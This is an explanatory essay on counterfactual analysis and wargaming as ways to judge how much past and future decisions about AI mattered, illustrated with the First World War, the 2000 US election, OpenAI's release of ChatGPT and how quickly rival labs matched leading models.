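# Counterfactual analysis and wargaming as methods for assessing strategic risks from AI

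## What are counterfactual analysis and wargaming, and what are they meant to test about AI?

Counterfactual analysis examines what would have happened if a past decision or event had gone differently. Wargaming puts people into roles in an invented conflict or crisis, lets them decide what to do, and shows them the results. Historians, political scientists and military staffs developed both methods to study wars and diplomatic crises long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). They are used for AI because companies and governments are making decisions about it that could matter a great deal, nobody can make the same decision twice, and it is hard to tell even afterwards which decisions made a difference.

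The release of ChatGPT was a decision of this kind. OpenAI opened the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022, as Fortune reported. Some weeks earlier, its executives had spent a whole meeting on whether to release it at all. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the meeting to CNBC in remarks carried by OODA Loop. He said that the company had few chips to spare and thought of itself largely as a maker of tools for developers and businesses, and that people were unsure a public chatbot was worth their time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to just try it. Willison (2023) quoted a press account of a staff betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. By the count of OpenAI's president, ChatGPT had a million within five days. The executives could easily have waited a year or offered the model only to developers. Would the rush into AI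 that followed have come later or more slowly, or would another company's chatbot have set it off a few months on?

Governments face the same question about their own decisions. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set exact thresholds. For example, exporters needed a licence to supply any Chinese plant making logic chips of certain advanced designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and officials would presume against granting one if the plant had Chinese owners. The stated aims were to slow China's military modernisation and to keep the technology from being used for surveillance and repression. Officials could have set different thresholds,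 waited until allied countries adopted the same rules, or left the trade unrestricted. China's AI industry might then be stronger today, though its chip makers might also have had less reason to catch up.

### Counterfactuals and contingency

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. The supposed change is the antecedent, and its claimed result is the consequent. In "if OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, its rivals would have released their own chatbots later too", the late release is the antecedent and the rivals' delay is the consequent. The political scientist Jack Levy also wants the causal path between the two spelled out. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), he points out that people who dislike counterfactuals make them anyway, because nearly every causal claim implies one. For example,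 anyone who holds that the export controls slowed China down also holds that China would have moved faster without them.

How much turned on a decision is a matter of degree, and the word for it is contingency: how much the probability of an outcome depends on that decision. For two options A and B,

contingency = P(outcome if the decision is A) − P(outcome if the decision is B)

If an international treaty on AI has a 30% chance of coming about after decision A and a 10% chance after decision B, the treaty's contingency on the decision is the difference, 20 percentage points.

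The treaty still fails seven times in ten after decision A, so a failed treaty would not show that the decision did nothing to make one more likely, and a signed treaty would not prove that the decision was needed. Of a hundred hypothetical worlds with decision A, thirty get a treaty. At most ten of those thirty would also have got one after decision B, so the treaty depended on the decision in at least twenty. A historian in one of the thirty cannot tell, just from seeing the decision and then the treaty, whether the treaty in her world depended on the decision.

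The formula also has no term for how close the decision itself was. Levy's example is the American presidential election of 2000. A handful of disputed ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president, so the antecedent is easy to imagine. Yet Frank Harvey, in a book-length study that Levy cites, argues that a Gore administration would probably have invaded Iraq too. His conclusion is contested, but if he is right, the war did not depend much on the election, even though the election was close. Similarly, Lightcap's account of the meeting at OpenAI makes a later release easy to imagine but leaves open whether it would have changed much.

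Much also depends on how the outcome is worded, especially its date. OpenAI's decision probably had a large effect on whether some chatbot would have a million users by the end of 2022, but hardly any on whether one would by 2030. Philosophers concerned with the very long run take this into account. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) split the value of a state of affairs into its significance, meaning its average value per unit of time, and its persistence, meaning how long it lasts. They then assess contingency, meaning how much of that value one agent's choice accounts for, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A choice that merely brings forward something important and lasting will score high on significance and persistence but low on contingency. They offer the framework as a heuristic and allow that others may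 suit some cases better.

### Only one history is observed

No one can observe the difference in the formula, because only one of the two worlds occurs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this general problem the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Let Y(u, t) be the result for a unit u that receives treatment t, and Y(u, c) the result for the same unit if it receives the alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c). In Holland's example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The pupil has only one test score at the end of the year, so the other score needed for the subtraction is missing.

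Holland described two ways scientists work around this problem. If a piece of laboratory equipment behaves the same from one day to the next, an experimenter can measure it under c on Monday and under t on Tuesday and subtract. Where units vary, a statistician can give t to some and c to others and compare the averages, which yields the average effect over a population but not the effect on any one member. Neither method helps much with the release of ChatGPT, because the unit is the whole course of events after November 2022. It can't be measured a second time, and there is no population of such histories to average over. The problem is also worse than Holland's formula suggests, because the one history that occurs doesn't reveal either of the two probabilities. We can observe whether there is a treaty, but not the 30% probability of one.

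The problem also applies to future decisions. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from a network of political scientists, explains that an investigator who plans an experiment in advance can choose which of the two outcomes to observe, but will still observe only one. Similarly, a government that has to pick between two licensing rules for AI next year will find out what follows the rule it picks, but what would have followed the other rule will be a counterfactual question.

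Evidence about the unobserved outcome therefore has to be indirect. For past decisions, it comes from documents, similar cases and generalisations that have held up elsewhere, and scholars have drawn up rules for telling a sound counterfactual from a convenient one. No documents exist yet for future decisions.

### Wargames

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where failing does no harm. A wargame doesn't have to involve war. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider require only human players, a scenario, rules and outcomes that depend on what the players do. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that a game about a natural disaster or economic cooperation would qualify under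 this definition. A tabletop exercise is a wargame played mainly by discussion, usually within a few hours and with few formal rules. Usage varies, however, and DEWH, a British defence wargaming team, places tabletop exercises on a scale between guided discussions and full adversarial wargames, reserving the word "wargame" for the latter.

Every such game needs adjudication, the procedure that determines the results of the players' moves. If one team orders a cyberattack on another's data centre, a rulebook, a computer model or a referee determines whether the attack works. The players then choose their next moves based on the result.

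Conclusions drawn from wargames can go wrong in two ways, which social scientists describe as problems of internal and external validity. Suppose a researcher runs twenty crisis games, gives players advice from an AI system in half of them, and finds more escalation in that half. The finding has internal validity if the advice caused the difference, rather than something else, such as more aggressive players in those ten games. It has external validity if the advice would sway real ministers in a real crisis in the same way. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) recommends playing enough games, keeping bias out of the scenario, recruiting players who resemble the real decision-makers, and making the game believable enough that they act as they would in life. It adds that most games fall short on at least one of these points. These demands also conflict, because simplifying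 a scenario so that only one thing varies tends to make it less like a crisis.

Three neighbouring methods are easy to confuse with counterfactual analysis and wargaming:

- Forecasting puts a probability on what will happen, and events later show how good the forecast was, whereas half of every counterfactual comparison concerns something that never happens.
- Game theory derives mathematically what players with given preferences would choose, whereas a wargame is a way of watching what people do choose.
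- A computer simulation calculates how events unfold from a model, and once software makes the decisions as well, NATO's handbook no longer counts the exercise as a wargame.

There is some dispute over whether wargames can be used to forecast. NATO Allied Command Transformation states that wargames are not predictive, and the Hoover Institution agrees that they can explain an outcome but not predict it. Tecott disagrees, arguing that if repeated games identify the causes of players' behaviour, they should also improve estimates of how likely that behaviour is when the same causes are present. She seems right about repeated games in which one factor varies, because these estimate the difference between two conditions, which is the same sort of quantity as contingency. A single game cannot provide such an estimate.

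### Where the methods come from

Counterfactual argument is about as old as written history. Herodotus held that the Persians would have conquered Greece if the Athenians had not beaten them at Salamis in 480 BCE, and some four centuries later Livy argued that Rome would have defeated Alexander the Great had he invaded. Some scholars read Livy's passage as a veiled criticism of the emperor Augustus, and critics have suspected ever since that people pick their counterfactuals to suit their politics. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed the method as a parlour game. Max Weber gave the classic defence of it in 1905, writing that to get at real causal connections "we construct unreal ones". Robert Fogel brought the method into economics in 1964 with *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, in which he tried to calculate what the American economy would have lost without railways. Levy credits the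 first systematic set of rules to Tetlock and Belkin's collection *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, which was not published until 1996.

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out battlefield manoeuvres, the *Kriegsspiel*, and the chief of the general staff recommended it to the whole army. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), a British general's game in 1905 showed that shipping the army to the Continent would take 34 days, not the seven the Admiralty had allowed. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played out a war with Japan so often that Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that only the kamikaze attacks had come as a surprise. His remark is weaker evidence of the games' foresight than it sounds, because he was looking back, and officers who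 play the same war in many different ways will hit on most of what can happen. In the 1950s, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, brought politics into the games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes two rival versions of a "Cold War Game" there. In the mathematicians' version, which was based on game theory, the players went to nuclear war several times. In the social scientists' version, which was far more realistic, they never did, and one participant wrote of a sense of crushing responsibility. The article attributes the difference to realism and the emotions it stirred. That may be right, but the two versions had different players as well as different rules, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Universities and the State Department adopted the social scientists' format.

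### How the two fit together

The choice between counterfactual analysis and wargaming depends mainly on how much has been recorded. Much is documented about ChatGPT and the chip controls, including what the executives worried about, what the rules required and what happened next. An analyst can change one decision, keep nearly everything else the same, and argue about the consequences. No such record exists for a decision that still lies ahead, such as how an American president would respond to news that a Chinese laboratory was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. The designers of a wargame create a record by having people play the decision-makers and writing down what they choose and why. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends games for rare events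 like this, on which evidence is hard to find. Tecott thinks scholars should use real data first where they exist.

The two methods also yield different kinds of evidence. Estimating contingency requires the probability of an outcome under each decision. A wargame provides little evidence about those probabilities, because the players make the decisions but an adjudicator determines the outcomes, using a rulebook, a model or his own beliefs. If the American team tightens its export controls and the Chinese team responds with a blockade of Taiwan, the game provides some evidence about how Beijing might respond, but almost none about whether the blockade would succeed.

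Practitioners of both methods advise against relying on either alone. Levy wants counterfactual analysis combined with comparisons of similar cases and with process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of how one event led to the next. NATO's handbook places wargames early in a research programme, followed by models and experiments to check the players' ideas.

The methods can also complement each other, because most counterfactuals about AI depend on what someone else would have chosen. For example, if OpenAI had waited a year to release ChatGPT, what would Google have done with the language models it already had? Internal documents might show which options Google's managers discussed, but hardly which one they would have chosen under pressures that never arose. A wargame with well-informed players could produce a few plausible answers, though its weakness would be that the players already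 know how ChatGPT turned out.

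## How is a historical counterfactual built and judged?

On 28 June 1914, the Bosnian Serb Gavrilo Princip killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary used the murder as a pretext for war with Serbia, and by early August most of Europe's great powers were fighting. Scholars have used counterfactuals to ask whether the First World War would still have happened if Princip had failed, and they disagree. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, the political scientist Lebow (2000) imagined the archduke and his wife coming home alive, and by Levy's account he concluded that the war would almost certainly not have happened. The historian Paul Schroeder concluded that by 1914 the war was practically unavoidable.

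The rules for judging such arguments come mainly from Tetlock and Belkin, Lebow, and Levy. Lebow found many of the existing rules unrealistic and too restrictive and offered eight of his own, and Levy later revised and extended the list. The three lists overlap a good deal, and the Sarajevo case can be judged by them step by step.

### Stating the change, the result and the path

Levy lists four things that "if Princip had failed" could mean: his shot missed, it missed the archduke but killed his wife Sophie, he never fired after the earlier bomb attack, or there was no attempt of any kind. The analyst has to choose one, because Vienna would hardly have reacted to Sophie's death as it would to an uneventful visit. The analyst also has to define the outcome, or consequent. "No war" might mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia or no world war, and it might cover only the summer of 1914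 or the next several years. Each added detail about how Princip failed makes that exact failure less likely, and Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

The next part is the path from the changed event to the outcome. In Lebow's version, as Levy reports it, Russia's army keeps growing after a peaceful summer. By 1917 it is so strong that the German generals have to give up the Schlieffen Plan, under which Germany would concentrate its forces against France and defeat it before the slower Russians were ready. Germany adopts a defensive plan instead and gains less by striking first, so it takes fewer risks in the next crisis, which passes without war.

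There are no records of a world in which the archduke lived, so the links in this path have to rest on generalisations. Tetlock and Belkin want these generalisations to agree with well-established theory and with statistical regularities. They also want them to predict new cases, a property they call projectability, which rules out ideas made up for a single case. Lebow's path, for example, depends on the idea that a state with a defensive war plan is more careful in a crisis, which a researcher could test on other states and crises. Levy adds that the altered world must start with the same leaders, beliefs, alliances and armies as the real one, apart from the antecedent itself.

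### Cotenability and the minimal rewrite

The analyst has to assume many things besides the antecedent, and all of them must be compatible with it and with each other, a requirement called cotenability. The standard example of a failure is Fogel's study of the railways, which argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without them, partly because inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could also have built railways.

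Lebow gives a subtler example, in which the change that makes an outcome seem likely might also have prevented it. Richard Nixon came very close to winning the presidency in 1960. He was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Kennedy's defence secretary to argue for restraint, so it seems reasonable to suppose he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But for the same reasons he might well have sent American forces into the faltering Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If that had brought down Castro, the Soviets would have had no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

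A similar mistake is possible in the Sarajevo case. An analyst who supposes that Princip fired and missed can't also assume that Austria-Hungary had no new quarrel with Serbia that summer, because conspirators would still have tried to murder the heir to the throne twice in one day.

The requirement of a minimal rewrite applies only to the antecedent, because the analyst is trying to find out how much would change afterward. The Sarajevo assassination meets this requirement very well. Princip's accomplice had already missed the archduke on the way to the city hall. In Lebow's account, Princip was lamenting the failure when the procession took a wrong turn and the archduke's car stopped right in front of him to let the cars ahead back up. Had the drivers kept to the planned route, the archduke would probably have lived. Levy thinks the attempt was more likely to fail than to succeed, and he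 draws the general rule that a rewrite is better when its antecedent was more likely beforehand and the real event less likely.

A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would be a bad antecedent for explaining the Cold War, because whatever had made the country democratic would have changed so much else. Scholars call the extreme cases "miracle" counterfactuals and use them to explore what a theory implies, not to explain a particular event. Supposing that a leader took a different option is a small change if he overlooked it because a message went astray, but a large one if he rejected it because his country couldn't afford it.

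Niall Ferguson's *The Pity of War* (1999) contains a counterfactual that breaks several of these rules. Ferguson argued that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the war, because its leaders would have felt safe enough to show restraint if they had added the 300,000 soldiers that General Ludendorff proposed in 1913. Lebow points out that the spending was politically impossible by Ferguson's own account. Ferguson also gives no grounds for thinking that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful. And if France and Russia had each added half as many soldiers, the German generals would have felt as insecure as before.

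### Would the war have come anyway?

The French and Russian response in that example is a redirecting counterfactual, a later development that brings history back towards its actual course. Levy's illustration is from Vietnam. Many people regard the Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as an important cause of American escalation. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that Pleikus were like streetcars, and that anyone who missed one could expect another shortly. (If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company's chatbot might have been the next streetcar.)

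After a counterfactual change, events can also return slowly to their actual course. Lebow cites two historians who think that the Spanish Armada could easily have landed an army in 1588 and that Spain would then have conquered England. They also think that the next Spanish king would have struggled to hold an overstretched empire together, and that England would have freed itself fairly soon.

Levy uses the same idea against Lebow. He finds Lebow's peaceful Europe of 1917 so plausible that German leaders would have seen it coming. As they watched Russia pull ahead, they would have had a strong motive to fight before it was too late. Lebow himself counts fear of Russia's growth among the main reasons Germany chose war in 1914, and that fear would have been even stronger a year or two later. Levy concludes that Germany's response to Russian growth would, in all likelihood, have led back to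 a world war.

Levy's last rule is to compare rival counterfactuals under the same criteria. His and Lebow's share an antecedent and differ only over the two or three years that follow it. Levy would begin by asking whether the other conditions behind the German decision of 1914 would have lasted or recurred in those years. By Lebow's account, one of them was the perceived need to support Austria-Hungary, and it isn't obvious that another crisis would have created the same need by 1917. Lebow also argues that upheavals on this scale depend on a catalyst with causes of its own, which may never arrive. Levy's objection makes Lebow's "almost certainly" hard to defend. But it doesn't quite justify Levy's own "in all likelihood", because he shows that Germany would have had a motive for war and says much less about what would have triggered it.

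### Schroeder's reversed question

Lebow starts from a small change and asks where it leads, whereas Schroeder started from the First World War and asked what would have had to be different for Europe to avoid it. Levy describes Schroeder's approach as a way of measuring how stable an outcome is. The analyst varies many antecedents to see how many must change, and by how much, before the outcome changes. The outcome was fragile if undoing one driver's wrong turn would have changed it, and robust if several governments would all have had to drop policies they had strong reasons to follow. Schroeder judged that avoiding the war would have taken too many changes and that they were too hard to make.

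He took this route because he saw a dilemma in the usual one. Nobody can work out what follows from a major change because it alters so much, while a minor change alters too little to explain anything important. Levy replies that small events can have very large consequences, citing the assassination of Franz Ferdinand in 1914 and the 2000 US presidential election. These are odd choices, because in the same article he argues that the First World War would probably have come without the assassination, and reports Harvey's argument that the invasion of Iraq would probably have come without Bush.

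Schroeder's method suits the question that interested him. Schroeder (2025) writes in *Prudence vs Recklessness* that the debate about 1914 is "not over who or what initiated the crisis" but over what lay behind it. Most historians hold Austria-Hungary and Germany mainly responsible. That verdict implies a counterfactual in which the two governments had another workable way to protect their interests. Asking what such an alternative would have required is a fair test of the verdict, even if neither government ever considered it.

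The method's weak point is how it counts changes. Whether a counterfactual needs "too many changes" depends on how the analyst divides them up, and even more on how long the peace has to last. Avoiding one wrong turn might have been enough to keep the peace through August 1914, but keeping it for a decade would have required much more.

For this reason, Lebow and Schroeder may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war in 1914 had a probability of 60% after the murder and 10% without it. The contingency of war in 1914 on the murder is then 50 percentage points. If war at some time before 1920 had a probability of 85% after the murder and 70% without it, the contingency of that outcome is only 15 points. Someone who accepted all four numbers could agree with Lebow about war in 1914 and with Schroeder about war before 1920.

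### A contingent election and a less contingent war

A Gore victory in 2000 passes the minimal-rewrite test about as easily as any antecedent could, so the argument over Harvey's study is about the consequent. By Levy's account, Harvey examined Gore's beliefs and personality, the views of his likely advisers, public opinion, American intelligence failures, and how Gore would probably have dealt with Saddam Hussein and with allied leaders. Harvey concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war as well, and inferred that Bush himself mattered less than most accounts suggest.

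Levy notes that before Harvey, few people in the long argument over Bush's responsibility had thought Gore's beliefs were relevant. They are relevant because if Gore and his advisers saw Iraq much as Bush did, Bush's own outlook can't have made much difference.

Harvey's argument is most open to challenge on cotenability. Public opinion and the intelligence reports of 2002 took shape under Bush. To the extent that his administration built support for the war, an analyst can't simply assume that Gore would have had the same support. No statistical regularity could settle the dispute, because there is no sample of presidents in Gore's position.

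Counterfactual studies like Harvey's can find that a decision made no difference, and Levy points out that many serious studies have done so. The historian Richard Evans, one of the method's chief critics, defines counterfactuals as changes that lead to a different outcome, which wrongly rules out such findings.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Most counterfactuals of any interest run through several steps, and the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

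P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps happened. If each step has a probability of 80%, a five-step path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, and a ten-step path has 11%. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately far-fetched case. If Mozart had lived to 65, he might have founded a new style, other artists might have taken it up, Romanticism might have faded, and nationalism might have stayed mild enough to spare Europe the world war and the Holocaust. If each such step has a probability of 50%, five steps give 3% and eight give about 0.4%.

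Lebow's own path to peace in 1914 has about five steps. No other crisis leads to war before 1917, Russia keeps growing, the German generals change their plan, the new plan removes the incentive to strike first, and the next crisis passes. At 80% each, that comes to 33%. A critic might conclude that war was twice as likely as peace, but this would be a mistake. The path can break at any step and Europe can still stay at peace for some other reason. Suppose that it does so in half of the cases in which the path breaks:

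P(peace) = 0.33 + (0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66

Peace is then twice as likely as the particular story of how it comes about. With ten steps instead of five, the story's probability falls to 11%, while the probability of peace falls only to 55%. Levy notes that Lebow did describe other paths away from war. War can also start in several ways, so a supporter of Schroeder doesn't have to say which crisis would have started it.

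What a counterfactual is supposed to establish therefore matters a great deal. Lebow asks researchers to say whether they mean one specific world, a set of worlds with something in common, or any world other than the real one. A claim about a broad set of worlds may remain defensible over many steps, far more than the few after which a claim about one specific world can't be defended. Levy makes distance a separate criterion, preferring short causal chains that cover short periods. He allows some exceptions, such as the value of the whole stock market, which is easier to predict over the long term than over the short.

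### How strict should the rules be?

The three lists differ mainly over theory.

| Requirement | Tetlock and Belkin | Lebow | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear antecedent, consequent and link | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotenability | Yes | Yes, including whatever made the antecedent possible | Yes |
| Minimal rewrite | Yes | Where possible; realism matters more than the number of changes | Yes |
| Agreement with established theory | Yes | Name any theory relied on | Yes, but limited generalisations will do |
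| Agreement with statistics | Yes | No | Other evidence can serve |
| Projectability | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the theory requirement |
| Short chains | No | Multiply the probabilities | Yes |
| Redirecting counterfactuals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with rivals | No | Consider other possible futures | Yes |

Lebow argues that the demand for established theory can't be met, because the study of international politics has no generally accepted theories. Existing theories mostly concern large things such as a country's form of government or the balance of power. An analyst who changes one of those has to rewrite a great deal of history, which the minimal-rewrite rule forbids. The best antecedents are illnesses, accidents and wrong turns, which no theory of politics covers.

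Statistical regularities can also mislead. Lebow cites research that found that, in American writing about Iran, supposed base rates for another country's motives often reflected ideology more than evidence. He rejects Ferguson's rule that historians should consider only alternatives that people at the time considered and wrote down. That rule would exclude the possibility that the archduke's driver kept to his route, and Levy agrees that it is too narrow. In *Forbidden Fruit* (2010), which Levy cites, Lebow warns that a hypothetical change is very unlikely to produce specific results long afterwards, but he treats this as a reason to be modest about such questions, not to avoid them.

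Lebow and Levy disagree largely because they want different things from counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, Lebow (2009) says their most important use is to show people how far their deepest assumptions rest on outcomes that might easily have been different. Levy wants to know whether a particular cause had a particular effect. Levy's stricter list of criteria is the right one to aim for when estimating how much a decision mattered, though few arguments will satisfy all of it. Lebow says his own criteria can weed out poor arguments but can't validate good ones, so an argument that meets only those might be coherent and still be wrong about what would have happened.

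### The historians' objections

E. H. Carr complained that counterfactuals are a parlour game because, in Levy's summary, their starting points are arbitrary, the story that follows is speculation, and writers shape it to suit themselves. Evans developed the last objection in *Altered Pasts* (2013), where he found that "wishful thinking is everywhere" in the genre.

The minimal-rewrite rule is the main answer to the charge that counterfactuals are arbitrary. Lebow accepts that some starting points are contrived. One example is Pascal's suggestion that Roman history depended on the shape of Cleopatra's nose, since nothing in the situation would have given her a different one. The wrong turn in Sarajevo did arise from the situation. But there were many near misses before 1914, and the rule gives no reason to study this one instead of another. Nor does it show that the murder was the most important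 cause of the war. Levy compares the murder to a dropped pass in the last minute of an American football match, which may decide the result even though many earlier plays also mattered.

To the objection that counterfactuals are speculative, Lebow replies that ordinary history also contains plenty of speculation. He and a colleague spent years in the archives of four countries and interviewed former officials, but still had no hard evidence of why Kennedy and Khrushchev made some of their main decisions. Carr himself wrote that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. A contributor to Perspectives on History (2015), the American Historical Association's magazine, remembered a professor who scorned the question of what would have happened if Princip had failed, but then answered it by saying that the war would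 have broken out sooner or later anyway.

These replies show that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, but not that counterfactuals are as well founded as other historical claims. Historians can check a claim about why Khrushchev sent the missiles against new documents, some of which turned up in the Gorbachev years, but they can never find documents from a 1917 in which the archduke was alive.

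Evans went further in 2014 and warned that such "fantasising" threatened to push aside efforts to explain the real past. The Counterfactual History Review's *Really?* (2014) answered that nearly all books on the First World War are still ordinary narratives, which seems right. Sunstein, in *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein*, sets the historians' scepticism against hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen. Historians who never consider alternatives have little protection against this bias.

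Wishful thinking is the hardest charge to answer. The rules expose careless cases, such as Ferguson's peaceful militarists, but the same person usually chooses the antecedent, picks the generalisations and decides which redirecting events are likely. Levy observes that scholars who believe in chance and scholars who believe in deep structural forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same case. Even the check for redirecting counterfactuals can serve a bias. In a survey that Lebow cites, the specialists most attached to general theories were also the most likely to conclude that history would have returned to its original course.

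Scholars also disagree on the standard of proof. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Forum 15* (2017), a discussion of Levy's article, argues that different research communities follow different rules, so what looks like one technique may serve a different purpose in each. None of the lists includes a method for turning a well-built argument into a probability. Levy finds it ironic that some scholars use counterfactuals to argue that the world is full of chance, then write about the altered world as though only one outcome were possible.

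## How much did past decisions about AI change what followed?

OpenAI's announcement describes ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the chatbot's release. People who were there have described how the company chose the release date.

### ChatGPT stays on the shelf

According to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman and OpenAI's other leaders shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools had failed to catch on among the staff and after programs such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a wave of interest in AI. Altman also hoped to release a chatbot before a competitor did, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a digest of a press article. Another Briefly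 digest, *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, mentions rumours about a chatbot at the rival company Anthropic, though a short summary is weak support for such a specific claim.

The antecedent can therefore be very small. OpenAI's staff could have liked one of the specialised tools, and the company could have left the chatbot unreleased for another year. In October 2022 this would have seemed more likely than what happened, which makes it a good minimal rewrite by Levy's standard.

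The next step is to ask what rivals would have done. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had an early version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. He said Anthropic held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to general use. Both companies opened chatbots to the public in March 2023.

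By Amodei's account, Anthropic waited until someone else had released a chatbot, decided that the race had begun, and only then released its own. Assuming the same release in a world without ChatGPT therefore breaks the cotenability rule, so an analyst can't use it to conclude that the public would have had a chatbot by March 2023 anyway. Google's timing may also have depended on ChatGPT's release.

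OpenAI itself is a better candidate. It released GPT-4, a much stronger model, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Staff who doubted that a chatbot was useful might have changed their minds once they had the stronger model. If OpenAI had offered GPT-4 only to developers, one of them could have built a chatbot with it.

Several uncertain substitutes can add up to a fairly certain outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of releasing a popular chatbot by the end of 2023 was 60% for OpenAI, 30% for Anthropic and 30% for Google. If the three decisions were independent,

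P(at least one release) = 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.80

The companies probably didn't decide independently, because each was watching the others, and companies that wait for one another can all keep waiting. That would make the 80% estimate too high. The calculation also leaves out smaller companies and open-source developers, and including them would raise the estimate.

The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 therefore had very little effect on whether the public would have a chatbot by, say, the end of 2024, but it had more effect on the timing. Without that release, a delay of a few months seems most likely, but a year is possible, because nobody knew how large the demand was. OpenAI's own staff had guessed far too low, and Google's managers had no reason to guess better. *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, a forum post about a later Anthropic model, criticizes people who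 worry about "race dynamics" for conflating different ways a release can affect rivals. ChatGPT probably affected rivals more by revealing a market than by revealing a technique, and a chatbot released later would have revealed the same market, only later.

Which company won was even more contingent. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting. The chatbot format may have been contingent too. According to the first Briefly digest, ChatGPT established the chatbot as the main way people use language models. If the specialised tools had succeeded, many people might have first used a language model inside a program for lawyers or programmers.

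Amodei also estimated that by holding Claude back, Anthropic probably gained the world "a few months". In his counterfactual, Anthropic releases Claude first and the race begins earlier in 2022. This assumes that Claude would have drawn as many users as ChatGPT, which is uncertain because Anthropic was less well known. If the rumours about Claude hastened OpenAI's decision, then Anthropic's restraint gained less time than he believes, because OpenAI felt the competition even before Claude was released. He also has an obvious interest in the answer. Still, his account is useful because it describes an actual case in which one leading company held back and another released a chatbot within months.

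### How soon does a rival catch up?

More recent data give a rough measure of substitution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times.

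Epoch AI's figure of about seven weeks is for how long a single model stays at the top, and the model that overtakes it often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro succeeded one another at the top between April and November 2025, so OpenAI led for about seven months. The figure therefore doesn't show that if a company held back its best model, another company would release an equally good one about seven weeks later.

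It is better to take each of OpenAI's leading models and look up when a competitor first reached the same score. The dates and scores that Epoch AI lists give these intervals for six of them:

| OpenAI model | Release | First rival to match it | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 98 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
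| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), 0.3 points short | 47 |

Since the end of 2024, rivals have taken between seven and fifteen weeks to match a new OpenAI model. If OpenAI had withheld one of these models and nothing else had changed, the public would have waited two or three months for an equivalent, compared with almost a year in 2023. ChatGPT belongs to that earlier period, so the figures from 2026 are a poor guide to how quickly anyone else would have released a substitute.

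The intervals are rough. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error, and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. But the index covers only models that people outside the company could test, so a rival with an equally good unreleased model, as Anthropic had in 2022, looks further behind than it is.

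### Followers learn from the leader

A more serious objection to these figures again concerns cotenability. Every date in the table comes from a world in which OpenAI released its models. Its rivals could test them, read what the company published about them, hire people who had worked on them, and show investors what was possible. If OpenAI had held them back, its rivals might have moved more slowly too.

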